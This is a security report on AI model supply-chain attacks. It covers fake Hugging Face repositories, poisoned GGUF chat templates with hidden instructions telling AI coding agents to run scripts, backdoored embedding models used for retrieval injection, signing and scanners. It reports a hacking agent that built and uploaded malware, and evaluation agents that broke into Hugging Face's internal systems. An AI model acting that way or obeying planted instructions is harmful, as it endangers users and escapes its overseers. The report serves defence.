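An attacker can take over a real name only if its owner abandons it, but a similar name is usually available. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* calls registering such names namesquatting or typosquatting. Attackers had already used this technique to spread malware through public Python and JavaScript package indexes. On Hugging Face, a squatter can pose as a whole organisation.

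In May 2026, a fake of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model from an account called Open-OSS topped Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The one difference was an instruction to download the repository and run its start.bat file on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

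The script in loader.py started with a dummy model and fake training messages, so it looked like ordinary machine-learning code. It then called a misleadingly named function, `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. After several more steps, a Windows program collected browser passwords, cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots and sent them to the attacker. On Linux and Mac computers the command failed silently.

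The victim had to run the script, so downloading the repository alone did no harm. Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories uploaded to another account on 24 April. Each had a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address.

A campaign in the autumn required its victims to do less. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes 31 malicious repositories that Pluto Security found on seven Hugging Face accounts. They posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. The attacker targeted servers with graphics cards, whose operators load models through programs such as Xinference and GPUStack. If the operator had allowed custom code, the malware ran before the program loaded any weights.

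The most popular of these repositories, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever someone stopped it and deleted rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. One later version could break out of its container and take over the server. By the time Pluto Security published its findings, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but another account still offered a copy.

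*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes an earlier case from March, in which a repository posing as Qwen2 held a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file instead of weights. Opening the file started a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The repository had 108 downloads in the three days before it was discovered.

On 24 November an AI agent published a set of fake models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report by JFrog, which concluded with high confidence that a hacking agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested them. JFrog could not identify the person directing it. The first fake, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, borrowed the name of Meta's Llama models. Its code collected passwords and keys from the machine that loaded it and saved them in the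 attacker's Hugging Face repository, so a company monitoring its network would have seen a connection to a site its data scientists use every day.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test ran the code on the agent's machine, which put its API key and database password in the repository. Five hours later the same account, now under a different name, published mistral-7b-utterance, a fake with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let their model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Blocking uploads would have stopped this theft even after the code had run.

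None of the fakes named in these reports posed as an embedding model, but the attackers could have chosen one. The names of small embedding models are just as easy to imitate, and many people copy them from tutorials.

### What the download counts show

The fake Privacy Filter had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considered both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, which is strong evidence of fake likes: a first name, surname and digits, or an adjective, noun and digits. The evidence about downloads is indirect, but faking them would have been easy. One computer could send 244,000 requests in 18 hours, which is fewer than four a second.

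Fake downloads can still lead to victims if they push a repository up the trending list, where people looking for a model will see it. HiddenLayer did not name any victims.

The fake Qwen2 models had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for qwen2-tiny by 28 October. Antipov reports no sign that the attacker inflated these numbers, but passes on the researchers' warning that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers.

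This campaign offers some evidence of real victims. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. Its researchers also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. In JFrog's case, the agent is the only known victim.

### A base rate for malicious models

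Scanning a whole hub gives a better idea of how common malicious models are than individual discoveries do. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan by the Malspark project that covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones. All five held GGUF files, a format for running language models on one's own computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories held such files, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious.

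An account called Mir2k published two of the five. Each had a Windows remote-access trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that loading programs never read. On 26 November, days after the first upload, Mir2k changed the models' chat templates, which are small programs that format a conversation before the model processes it. The new templates included an instruction to start every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and launch the trojan. The other three models came from an account called timdedid, and their templates contained hidden instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

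The rate of one in 45,000 covers only poisoned chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. The scan would have missed a repository with a malicious Python file or altered weights. It also could not count models that Hugging Face had already removed, such as those JFrog had reported two days earlier. JFrog's older count of 400 malicious models among more than a million gives a rate up to 18 times higher, but it covered other kinds of attack and may have included researchers' tests.

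A hub-wide average is also a poor measure of one team's risk. The uploaders advertised all five models as uncensored or stripped of refusals, and few people look for an embedding model under those labels. Embedding models don't normally use a chat template either.

The headline of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but in the text Düzgün gives the figure as 2,428 downloads and explains that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The number of people harmed may be far lower. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the template that triggers it. People with later copies would still have had to run the command themselves.

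### Hashes and pinning

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of the files was still available under a different name on Ollama, another site that distributes models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report, identified the copy without downloading the model, by comparing the file's hash with the one Düzgün had published.

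A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. For SHA-256, the method used here, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A SHA-256 hash therefore identifies a file's contents regardless of its name or source.

Pinning uses hashes to fix a download to one version. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which records every change as a commit. Git calculates the commit's identifier from the files and the previous history, so different files give a different identifier. The ticket team can pin its model by adding that identifier to the loading line:

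```python
model = SentenceTransformer(
    "sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2",
    revision="the full commit identifier goes here",
)
```

The library then loads that commit even if the main branch later changes. The `revision` setting also accepts a branch or tag name, but the repository's owner can point either one to another commit, so only the full commit identifier fixes the version.

Pinning also protects against a re-registered account. The attacker's new repository would not contain the pinned commit, so the download would fail. If the attacker had kept a copy of the old repository and uploaded its history, a team that had pinned the commit would get the original files. Pinning an embedding model also keeps new vectors comparable with the stored ones.

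A pin doesn't show that the chosen version was safe. A user who had pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would have avoided the changed template but would still have had the trojan on disk. A pin also wouldn't have kept the fake Privacy Filter's behavior the same, because its script fetched its command from another website, and the attacker could replace that command at any time without changing the repository.

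Pinning a model's repository may also leave its custom code free to change if the Python files come from a second repository. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for pinning that code. A team that sets only `revision` can easily believe it has pinned everything.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning models and, for sensitive systems, scanning and verifying the model, then keeping a copy in storage the company controls. They also advise companies to search their code for model names and review them like any other dependency. The search only lists the names, so someone still has to decide which ones to trust.

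### The break-in at Hugging Face

A pinned download still relies on the hub to send the right files. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. They got in through a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The software that processed datasets had two unsecured ways to run code. One was a remote code loader, much like the feature that lets models include their own Python files. From the machine running this software, the intruders collected credentials for cloud systems and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

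Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, and it found its published software packages clean. The security company Elastic reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the intruders accessed was solutions to hacking exercises in five datasets. So there is no reason to think the ticket team received an altered model that summer.

The incident still matters because of what the intruders could have done. Hexnode, a software company, reports in its summary that the agents recovered 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials with write access. Someone with write access to a popular model can change its main branch under its genuine name, without registering anything. Pinning protects against that, but it offers less protection against an intruder who controls the hub's storage and could send different files for the pinned commit. To be sure of noticing,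 the team would have to recalculate the hashes itself and compare them with a list from outside the hub.

### What a signature adds

A signature makes such a list possible and shows who vouches for it. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool called model-signing. Maruseac, Sablotny and two colleagues (2025) write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it supports models of any format and size. The four worked at Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer.

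The publisher runs a signing tool on the model's folder. The tool calculates a hash for each file and signs a list of the hashes. The publisher can sign with their own secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But publishers have to keep secret keys safe for years, and a thief who gets one can sign anything in the publisher's name.

Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, avoids this by tying each signature to a login. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore establishes who is signing through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a public log. Publishers who watch the log can discover signatures that others have made in their name.

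To verify a model, the ticket team runs the tool on its own copy. The tool recalculates the hashes, compares them with the signed list and checks the signature. The team must also specify whose signature it expects and which login service the signer uses, as the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show.

This last step is also open to impersonation. The attacker behind Open-OSS could have signed the fake Privacy Filter with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. If a team had copied the expected identity from the fake's model card, the fake would have passed verification. The team has to get the identity from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the publisher's website.

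| What goes wrong | Pinning to a full commit | Verifying the expected publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with the publisher's hub password changes the main branch | The team keeps the old version | Verification fails, unless the thief can also sign as the publisher |
| A stranger re-registers a deleted account | The download fails or returns the old files | Verification fails |
| The team picks a fake at the start | No protection | Protects only if the team knows who the real publisher is |
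| An intruder at the hub swaps the files | Protects only if the team checks the hashes independently | Verification fails |
| The publisher's own model is harmful | No protection | No protection |

OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*, which describes a later version of the tool, says users can check claims for themselves "rather than having to just trust the model trainer". They can check that a certain publisher signed these exact files, but they still have to trust the publisher about how the model behaves.

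The protection also depends on which files the publisher signs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on a common arrangement in which publishers sign some files, such as the weights, but not templates or metadata. An attacker can change the unsigned files without breaking the signature. Signing the whole folder and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this. For an embedding model, the unsigned files could include modules.json and config.json, which attackers could use to run code through the 2026 flaws.

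People often run a modified copy of the model that the publisher signed. Many use quantized versions, in which someone has rounded the weights to make the files smaller. Rounding changes the files' hashes, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap". Someone who downloads a quantized copy from a stranger needs either that stranger's signature or a way to repeat the rounding and get the same file.

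### Who signs and who checks

The largest known adopter of model signing is Nvidia, which signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Checking signatures seems to be much less common than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) reports real adoption by publishers but says that checking at download is still manual. The closest thing to an automatic check it found is an add-on for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The add-on verifies a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts, and Red Hat includes a version in one of its products. The add-on covers only servers where an administrator has set it up, so it probably doesn't cover a data scientist's notebook.

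*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) argues that the trade in open models carries significant risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. For instance, an attacker may replace a model with malware, or a developer may have trained it on poisoned data. The paper proposes that publishers use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove properties of their training datasets. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) also proposes extending signing to tamper-proof records of a model's metadata.

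One objection is that signing models is premature and takes too much work. Signing takes a single command, so most of the work is in managing identities and getting users to check signatures. Publishers have little reason to sign while few users verify, and users can't verify unsigned models. In the 2026 attacks, signatures would have done little for people who chose an unknown account's Qwen2 or followed a model card's instructions to run a script, since they hadn't even checked the account name. The stronger argument for signing comes from re-registered accounts and stolen credentials, where the name is right and only the files have changed.

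The ticket team doesn't have to wait for publishers to sign their models. It can review its copy of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, sign the whole folder with its own key, and have the embedding script verify the signature at every start. In the shared-folder attack on sentence-transformers, the intruder had to edit modules.json, so verification would have failed before the library read the file. The team would have to keep the signing key where someone with access to the folder could not use it.

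## Embedding models whose weights have been tampered with

A valid signature shows who published a model, but the publisher may have trained it to misbehave. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a certain phrase. A backdoored embedding model ranks documents normally until a question contains the trigger. It can come as a safetensors file with no Python code beside it, so file scanners that look for malicious code can't detect the backdoor. Researchers have built such models repeatedly since 2021, and the attack works well in their tests, but none of their studies describes a case outside the laboratory.

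### How a trigger changes a ranking

Suppose a customer asks the ticket team's search tool how to get a refund, and an attacker wants the tool to return a ticket that tells customers to phone a fraudulent number. In an invented example with two-number vectors, the model turns the question into (0.6, 0.8). The right ticket has the same vector, and the attacker's ticket has (1, 0). Because all these vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity with the question is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0 for the right ticket and 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 for the attacker's.

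If the question contains the trigger, the tampered model produces (0.96, 0.28) instead:

| Question | Vector | Similarity to the right ticket | Similarity to the attacker's ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| With the trigger | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.8 | 0.96 |

The attacker's ticket now ranks first. Both tickets and their stored vectors are unchanged, so inspecting the database would reveal no tampering. A rule that rejects weak matches would not help either, because a score of 0.96 looks like an excellent match.

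*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that raising every score by the same amount would not change the ranking. The trigger therefore has to lift the attacker's document above its strongest competitors, and there may be many close competitors among 200,000 tickets.

An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data. If some of the training pairs match questions containing the trigger with the attacker's document, the model learns that connection along with the ordinary ones. Researchers have also changed the weights of a finished model directly.

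*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a paper on language models, uses two numbers to describe a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. The attacker needs both to be high, since the owner would notice a drop in clean accuracy. Ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy, and the paper notes that "to find [the trigger] by testing, you would have to guess it".

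### What the experiments found

The early work was on images. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes a backdoor in an image encoder, an embedding model for pictures. Classifiers that other people built on the tampered encoder inherited the backdoor, even for different tasks. The tests included encoders from Google and OpenAI, and existing defences were insufficient. The sales analyst's predictions of cancellations could inherit a backdoor in the same way.

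Three studies from 2024 applied the idea to text search. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used grammar mistakes as the trigger, so ordinary users would set it off without knowing. The attack targeted DPR, a search model from 2020, and also planted 10,000 passages in a collection of 21 million. Success depended heavily on how the victim trained the model, which this attacker could not control. On one set of questions, the success rate ranged from 3% to 60%, depending on which unrelated passages the victim used as contrast during training.

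*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) put several triggers into one model, each leading to a different false answer. Some triggers were odd letter combinations that only the attacker would type, and others were everyday phrases such as "Can you tell me". *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) used a whole topic as the trigger. Any question about Alzheimer's disease, or about nutrition in another test, retrieved a planted document with instructions for the language model to recommend a possibly harmful link or advertise a food delivery service.

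Later studies used newer models or made the attack harder to resist. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) altered the embedding model Contriever so that chosen questions retrieved an instruction to stop checking the other retrieved texts for errors. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered two popular current models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3. Their attack responds to 100 chosen questions per dataset and has no separate trigger phrase.

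Xu and colleagues studied an AI agent that searches several times before it answers, rewording its query each time. They used the word "author" as the trigger and promoted an existing Wikipedia passage about Pavia Cathedral.

| Study | Embedding model | Poisoned share of training data | Result when triggered | Cost to normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | DPR | 20% | An attacker's passage in the top five for 9% to 52% of questions | Top-five accuracy at most 1.1 points lower |
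| Cheng and colleagues | DPR | 2% | The attacker's answer to 77% to 90% of questions | 1.2 to 4.0 points fewer correct answers |
| Clop and Teglia | GTE-large-en-v1.5 | Not given | The planted document first for 97% to 100% of questions | Precision at most 1 point below a cleanly fine-tuned model |
| Dai and colleagues | Contriever | None, weights changed directly | The attacker's answer to 94% of questions | Less than 1% on a standard benchmark |
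| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3 | None, weights changed directly | On average, 4.84 to 5.00 of the attacker's five passages in the top five | Other searches largely unaffected |
| Xu and colleagues | E5 and Contriever | 9.1% | The chosen document in the top three in every search for 99.8% to 100% of questions | Answer score 0.3 to 2.4 points lower |

Cheng and colleagues' figures come from Natural Questions, one of their question sets, with the attacker's own triggers and four language models. Dai and colleagues' 94% comes from the same question set with one language model, GPT-4o mini.

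The success rates are not comparable because some count documents found and others count false answers. The result from Liu and colleagues is also less dramatic than it looks, because much of the attack's success on two of the datasets came from the attacker passages themselves. Before they altered the model, an average of 2.65 of the five passages were already in the top five on Natural Questions, and 4.72 were on HotpotQA. The altered weights made the most difference on a third dataset, MS MARCO, where the average rose from 1.87 to 4.84.

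The last column is more consistent. In every study, a team that compared the tampered model with a clean one on ordinary questions would have seen little or no loss in performance. In Clop and Teglia's study, it would have seen an improvement over the original model, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) raised precision on one collection from 0.48 to about 0.52, whether or not the data contained the backdoor.

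Xu and colleagues also measured the damage to the agent's answers using F1, a score out of 100 for how well the words of an answer match the correct one. With the Pavia Cathedral backdoor, the trigger lowered F1 by 22 to 30 points, and the agent's extra searches, about one per question, did not make up the loss. Another version of the backdoor simply pushed useful passages down the ranking. When asked who was known as the "Georgia Peach", the agent answered Ty Cobb after two searches, but it gave up after five when the word "author" was added to the question.

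A third version steered the agent towards passages that kept it searching. At the strongest setting, each triggered question took 78% to 88% more searches, and answers took up to 126% longer. A company that pays for its language model by the word would also pay for the extra searches.

An ordinary question can contain the trigger by chance. Xu and colleagues tried 90 unmodified questions that contained the trigger word "author", and the answer score fell by 14 to 35 points. An attacker who picks a common word reaches more people but also gives the victim more chances to notice the tampering.

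The table does not include all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but that model was trained on paired texts in much the same way as most of the models listed, so there is little reason to think it is immune.

### Planting a document instead

An attacker can also leave the model alone and add a misleading text to the collection, written to rank highly for certain questions. This is called document poisoning or corpus poisoning. It is by far the easier attack against the ticket team, since any customer can add a text by sending in a ticket.

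A planted text can also have a trigger. *Phantom* (2024) describes a single document that an unmodified embedding model retrieves only when the question contains a chosen phrase, such as "LeBron James". The attack also worked on Nvidia's Chat with RTX. A team that sees a strange result for one phrase therefore can't conclude that someone has altered its model.

Clop and Teglia compared the two attacks directly. They measured how often the attacker's document came first:

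| Topic and collection | Planted document, normal model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, 3,633 medical documents | 63% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's disease, over 5 million general documents | 17% | 99% |
| Nutrition, 3,633 medical documents | 14% | 97% |
| Nutrition, over 5 million general documents | 6% | 98% |

The backdoor was far more successful on the broad topic. On the narrow one, planting was nearly as successful if the system retrieved 20 documents instead of one, at 91% compared with 99% for the backdoor. The planted documents were also fairly simple passages that ChatGPT wrote to fit the topic. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval of planted text across embedding models, from small open models to large commercial ones. The attacker needed up to 150,000 requests to an embedding model but no access to its weights. Clop and Teglia's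 table probably understates what planting can achieve now.

A planted text may be retrieved and still not affect the language model's answer. Dai and colleagues tested five earlier planting attacks, whose average success rate fell from 82.3% to 22.3% when the language model was instructed to check the retrieved text or use its own knowledge. Their own attack avoids this problem by having the tampered embedding model deliver an instruction not to check. On GPT-4o mini, it succeeded 46 percentage points more often than the best planting attack. That advantage is the best argument that an attacker might go to the trouble of tampering with the weights.

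Most of the backdoors in these studies also need a planted document, so the attacker has to get both a model and a text into the victim's system. The main exception is Xu and colleagues' attack, which promotes a document that is already there. Deleting a planted ticket ends the attack that relies on it, but a tampered model may still promote or suppress other documents. Replacing the model removes the backdoor but leaves the planted text, which a new model may rank just as highly.

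### How realistic the threat is

The attacker's main difficulty is getting the victim to use the altered weights. Clop and Teglia assume that the victim will fine-tune a model on the attacker's dataset, which they acknowledge makes the attack harder. Liu and colleagues describe an easier route, in which the attacker downloads a public embedding model, changes it and republishes it on a hub.

Many teams download adapted embedding models from someone other than the original developer. Dai and colleagues counted more than 355 fine-tuned and 67 quantized versions of the embedding model bge-m3 on Hugging Face, and at least 161 third-party versions of the multilingual-e5-large series. A Korean version of bge-m3 had more than 85,000 downloads, though nothing suggests that anyone tampered with it. Teams often have a good reason to choose an adapted model, such as better results in their own language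 or smaller files.

A team that uses the official all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is much safer. To tamper with its weights, an attacker would have to be the model's publisher, gain write access to its repository, or work inside the company that uses it. Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose own service provider alters the search model to promote certain products.

Some of the attacks also require knowledge of the victim's documents. Xu and colleagues built theirs with a public collection of Wikipedia passages. The ticket team's collection is private, so a stranger who publishes a model for general use cannot pick one of its tickets to promote. The attacker could submit a ticket, but would need to know which company was using the model. A backdoor that makes search worse for everyone would probably require less of this knowledge, though it would also benefit the attacker less.

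Fine-tuning a suspicious model on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor. Xu and colleagues continued training one of their models on 27,500 clean pairs for up to 30 passes. They also tried setting the smallest 30% of the eligible weights to zero first. Even the best results left triggered questions 23 to 30 points below ordinary ones. Another method, which had worked on image classifiers, adds a known backdoor and then trains it away. Here it removed the known backdoor but not the attacker's.

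These tests used general question-answering data, and fine-tuning on a company's own tickets might have a different effect. Still, a team shouldn't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model has removed any tampering.

Xu and colleagues used no production systems or real users, and the other studies mostly ran on public question sets. The lack of known cases of tampering is only weak evidence that there are none, because somebody whose search tool occasionally returns a bad ticket will probably blame the model's quality.

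Attackers have easier options than tampering with weights. A malicious pickle or Python file can steal the database password within seconds of loading, while a backdoor in the weights only influences which documents people see. Such a backdoor makes sense mainly for someone who wants to mislead a particular organisation over a long period, or to promote a product. For a typical ticket team, it is a much smaller risk than code that runs on loading.

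### Looking for a backdoor

Xu and colleagues tested seven detection methods on their own backdoored models. They took 1,000 questions, 30 of which contained the trigger naturally, and checked whether each method scored those 30 noticeably differently from the rest. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered question scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The table shows the average distance from an AUROC of 50%, so 0 means no better than chance and 50 means perfect separation.

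| Method | What it examines | Backdoor that hides useful passages | Backdoor that promotes one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | The direction in which the question vectors vary most | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Top-results instability | Whether harmless extra words change the results | 44.6 | 34.0 |
| Activation Clustering | Whether the question vectors form an unusual group | 41.2 | 35.3 |
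| Trigger search, based on PICCOLO | Artificial input that moves this model's vectors more than a clean model's | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Trigger search, based on Neural Cleanse | The same, in separate runs | 38.2 | 25.0 |
| STRIP | How varied the results are when questions are mixed | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| RAP | How far harmless extra words move the vector | 11.4 | 6.3 |

Several of these numbers are high, but they overstate how useful the methods are. The measure counts a method as good even if it gives triggered questions unusually low scores, and a team that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether to look for high or low scores. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary questions would also produce about 48 false alarms from the 970 in this test, more than the number of triggered questions. The methods also flag individual questions and don't determine whether the model itself has been tampered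 with.

The methods that look for unusual vectors can find triggered questions only if the sample contains some. The word "author" occurs in ordinary questions, but a meaningless string known only to the attacker would not appear in the ticket team's past questions. Trigger search doesn't need triggered questions because it works backwards from the model's behaviour, but in this test it needed a clean version of the same model for comparison. A team that has a clean version could use that instead, unless it wants to check a fine-tuned copy that performs better.

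Attackers can also prepare for these checks. Xu and colleagues showed that processing a backdoored model further can weaken most of the detection signals without disabling the backdoor.

Other studies examined the training data or the weights. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found that two detection methods, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, did not reliably detect small numbers of poisoned examples. A check of individual words and symbols caught every poisoned example from the older attacks for two of the triggers' targets, but the paper's own attack was designed to be harder to find. These checks help companies that train models on outside data, but people who download a finished model seldom have its training data to inspect.

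*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* argues that the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights can reveal the trigger, so testers would not need to guess the phrase. However, the paper is about language models, and an embedding model might behave differently.

Some defences target the questions or documents. Long and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question before the search can remove the grammar mistakes that trigger their backdoor, but it may also change the question's meaning. Filtering out unnatural text did not work because a language model gave planted and ordinary passages similar plausibility scores. Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for odd clusters in the database and taking a vote among several sources of knowledge, but they tested neither.

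### Comparing with a second model

A more practical check for the ticket team is to run the same questions through a second embedding model from an unrelated publisher and compare the rankings, since the vectors themselves aren't comparable. In the refund example, a clean second model would still put the right ticket first, and the tool could flag the question for a person to review because the rankings differ. The team has to compare rankings on real questions as they come in, because a fixed test set is unlikely to include the trigger. They also have to store a second set of vectors, which is affordable for 200,000 tickets.

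The evidence for this check is indirect. Dai and colleagues report that their attack evaded ensemble retrieval, which combines the results of several search models. Combining results is a weaker defense than comparing them, because the attacker's document can stay on the combined list without anyone noticing that only one model retrieved it. But two untampered models also disagree quite often, so the team would have to learn how much disagreement is normal before it could interpret an alarm.

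Checking search logs is easier and can also reveal tampering. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the original models never returned the Pavia Cathedral passage for any of the 1,000 ordinary questions in each test, while the backdoored models returned it for 1.8% to 2.7% of those questions, even without the added trigger. A ticket that keeps appearing for unrelated questions is worth checking, although it may just be very general, and a more careful attacker might leave fewer such traces.

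Given these limits, where the weights came from is better evidence than any test of how they behave. If a repository claims to hold an exact copy of a known model, the team can compare the file's hash with the original's. A file that has only been converted to another format without rounding will have a different hash, but a short script can check that every weight is the same. Neither comparison works for a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning changes the weights. A team that needs a fine-tuned model can fine-tune the original developer's model itself, using training pairs it has checked.

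## How well model scanners work

Model scanners search files for code that could run when someone loads a model. They mainly check pickle files, mostly skip a repository's Python files, and can't detect a backdoor in the weights. Within those limits, the better ones catch nearly all known attacks. But malicious models are so rare that almost every alarm is false, and a dangerous file can get the label "Safe" because no scanner could read its format.

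### What Hugging Face runs on uploads

Hugging Face runs four scanners on public models. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, checks every file for known malware each time someone changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. ClamAV used to miss malicious pickles, but its maker, Cisco, says it now detects dangerous code in common model files.

Picklescan, which Hugging Face developed with Microsoft, reads a pickle's instructions without running them and lists the functions and classes the file would import. Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, joined Picklescan in October 2024 and also covers several other formats, including that of Keras, a library for building neural networks. JFrog's scanner followed in March 2025. It analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code is often harmless, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. In October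 2025, the malware-checking service VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear beside the other scanners' results.

Hugging Face warns in *Pickle Scanning* that its check is "not 100% foolproof" and that the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports "in a best-effort manner". Users remain responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

### Allowed and forbidden functions

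Most pickle scanners compare a file's imports with a list. A denylist contains functions known to be dangerous, such as `eval`, and the scanner flags any file that imports one. An allowlist contains functions known to be harmless, and the scanner flags any file that imports anything else. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist, and picklescan combines the two.

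Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, argues in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that a denylist can never be complete because it would have to cover dangerous functions from virtually every Python library. An allowlist avoids that problem but flags every legitimate function that nobody has reviewed yet.

A scanner that checks functions against a list classifies them by name, regardless of how they are used. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Image-recognition models of the YOLO family use it to fetch the method that performs their normal calculation. An attacker can use it to fetch the function that runs operating-system commands, and the scanner has to treat both uses the same way.

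The labels can be hard to interpret too:

| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| Safe, or No issue | The scanner found nothing it looks for, possibly because it doesn't support the format |
| Caution | Picklescan found imports that are probably on neither of its lists |
| Suspicious | Guardian found something that could run code, whatever its purpose |
| Unsafe | A scanner found a forbidden import or code that runs, which may still be harmless |
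| Not a pickle, or Not a model | The scanner did not examine the file as a model |
| Queued, or no label | The scan is waiting, still running or has failed |

Protect AI flags code regardless of its purpose because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, but because of this policy, the figure is a poor measure of how many models were malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that not every model Hugging Face marks as dangerous is malicious, and that some malicious models are not marked.

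### Eleven test files

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested Hugging Face's scanners with files whose contents they knew. They had found six flaws in Keras and Skops that let a model file run commands when someone loaded it. Skops is Hugging Face's library for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library.

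Both libraries offer alternatives to pickle, advertised as safer, that store a model's structure as JSON, a plain text data format. But the libraries convert that text back into Python objects and functions, and gaps in their checks let an attacker choose harmful ones. The team reported the flaws, and the maintainers fixed them.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a working exploit for each one, with Hugging Face's permission and without disguising the code. Each exploit opened a command shell. They added five Keras models for comparison. Three had a Lambda layer, which can hold Python code written by the model's author. That code opened a shell in one model and did nothing in the other two.

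| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Keras exploit | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Second Keras exploit | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Third Keras exploit, in an older format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two Skops exploits | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Third Skops exploit, a pickle | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmful Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
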